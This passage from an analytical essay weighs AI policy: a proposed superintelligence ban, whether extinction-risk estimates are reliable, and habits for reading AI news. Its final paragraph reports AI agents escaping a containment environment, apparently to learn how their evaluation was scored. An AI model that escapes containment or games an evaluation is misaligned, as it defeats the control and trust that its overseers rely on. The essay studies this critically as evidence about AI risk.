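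The same difficulty affects the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law, and The Blaze reports that President Trump rejected the idea because he thinks America should lead the AI race.

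Anyone who bans precursors to superintelligence assumes that there will be some and that people will recognise them in time. That is reasonable if progress is gradual. If LLMs keep improving along the present trend, regulators will see many intermediate systems over several years. If Byrnes is right, they might see almost none. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of work, which a team of 30 could finish in a year or less.

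The choice of traits matters too. Lawmakers can describe what a system does, such as outperforming experts in many fields, or how developers make it, such as training it with more than a certain amount of computation. A rule about what a system does applies however the system was built, but takes effect only after somebody has built and tested it. A rule about how developers make a system can take effect earlier, but only for methods that lawmakers know about. Both kinds of rule can also cover too many systems. Reason's headline makes this complaint, which is serious if today's useful systems already have the listed traits.

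In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This assumes that superintelligence would come by Good's route, in which machines design their successors. METR's findings about Anthropic make that assumption more reasonable than it would have been a year earlier. But Byrnes doesn't think a sudden jump to superintelligence requires AI to improve itself, so if he is right, even a perfectly enforced ban could fail to prevent one.

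A reader of Newport's post thought a global ban on superintelligence would be fairly easy to defend politically, because it would not take away anything people already have. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop companies from building stronger LLMs, in case the next upgrade is dangerous. The reader thought this would be much harder to defend, since people would lose something they could expect to enjoy soon. The disagreement depends on how well anyone can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. The reader expected AI experts to be able to agree on a danger zone if they wanted to, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands these systems well enough for that.

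### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that governments should not base restrictions on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing these judgements as numbers makes them look more rigorous than they are.

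A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. If someone says 1 percent for an event whose real probability is 1 in 10,000, the event will almost certainly not happen, and nobody will be able to tell that the estimate was a hundred times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

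Estimates of the risk from superintelligence are poor. AI researchers' answers in surveys range from zero to 70 percent and depend on how the question is put. Estimates of when superintelligence might arrive are somewhat better, because forecasters can test them against milestones along the way, as they did with Cotra's. But these timelines don't cover what superintelligence will do.

The safety researcher who argued with Newport wrote that people shouldn't wait for proof before acting on a risk. Nobody can prove that a heater next to the curtains will start a fire, he said, but people should still move it. Nobody can prove that China will invade Taiwan within twenty years either, but the probability is obviously between 1 and 99 percent, and governments plan for it. He thought any probability from 20 to 80 percent was reasonable for superintelligence within twenty years, and that any probability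 in that range justifies serious planning.

His heater example shows why a risk well below 50 percent can justify action. Suppose a smoke alarm costs $100 and halves the expected damage from a fire that would otherwise destroy a $300,000 house. The alarm is worth buying if the chance of such a fire is more than 1 in 1,500. The owner doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because the alarm is a good purchase either way.

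But moving a heater takes little sacrifice, and stopping the development of AI would take much more. When a policy demands that much, it matters a great deal whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so unreliable estimates do the most damage. A plausible danger isn't enough to justify a precaution however large the sacrifice. Another of Newport's readers pointed out that scientists consider alien life plausible, and that Stephen Hawking warned that contact with it could be a disaster, yet people still send radio signals into space.

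The two sides agree about more than it seems, because both can support measures that are worth taking even if the risk is small, such as requiring companies to report incidents or test their systems. They disagree about more burdensome measures such as a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't settle that disagreement, because a government that decides against a ban is also relying on an estimate, namely that the risk is too low to justify one, and that estimate isn't more reliable just because it has no number attached.

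A forecast can be wrong by being too early or too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander criticizes people who dismissed Cotra's forecast because it might be wrong. He describes their mistake as reasoning that since no model is exactly right, everything will stay normal. The forecast probably was wrong, but because its date was too late. Other forecasts have been too early, as when Good and Moravec predicted machines that didn't arrive on time. An unreliable forecast is therefore a reason to take a wider range of dates seriously, both early and late, rather than to pick the most comfortable or most alarming one.

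### Some working rules

These cases suggest a few habits for reading news about AI, and one is to identify the claim being made before arguing about the evidence. When Newport asked in 2025 whether AI might not get much better, a reader of his post objected that his question was about LLMs, not AI in general. The reader wrote that people had invented language, science and an economy without outside help, so some kind of AI could clearly do much more than the models of the time. The two could have agreed that GPT-5 was disappointing and still disagreed about whether AI could get much better.

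It also helps to judge good and bad news by the same standard. After GPT-5 came out, one commentator quoted by Zvi suspected that if a rival released a better model, the story would quickly change from "AI is hitting a wall" to "OpenAI has lost its lead". People who would have changed their story that easily had not learned much about AI from GPT-5.

The best protection against this is for people to say beforehand what would change their minds. METR's time horizon lets them be specific. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 330 hours by the end of 2027. If it returns to its earlier pace of doubling every seven months, it will be just under 100 hours. Someone who expects superintelligence soon because progress is accelerating could promise now to move their predicted date later if the longest horizon is still below 100 hours at the end of 2027, and a sceptic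 could promise to move theirs earlier if it passes 300. Both would have to agree in advance on the set of tasks used to measure it.

Readers should also allow for what a speaker stands to gain. An AI company profits if investors think its technology is about to transform the world. A chip maker may profit if governments think selling chips abroad is safe. Campaigners have books to sell and organisations to fund. Readers can ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. If an executive would promise superintelligence within three years whatever his researchers had found, his promise is no evidence that it will arrive. A warning that might lead to tighter regulation of the speaker's own company is usually better evidence, though it can also advertise how powerful the product is.

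Evidence that AI is capable is not evidence that it is dangerous. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that machines can do very difficult mathematics, but not whether they would obey the people who run them. The Hugging Face incident did not require superintelligence, but it is much better evidence about danger, because OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation was scored. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from this incident would have to argue that more capable systems will also have aims their developers didn't intend, and that people will be unable to stop them. Better models make the second claim more plausible, but the first needs separate evidence.
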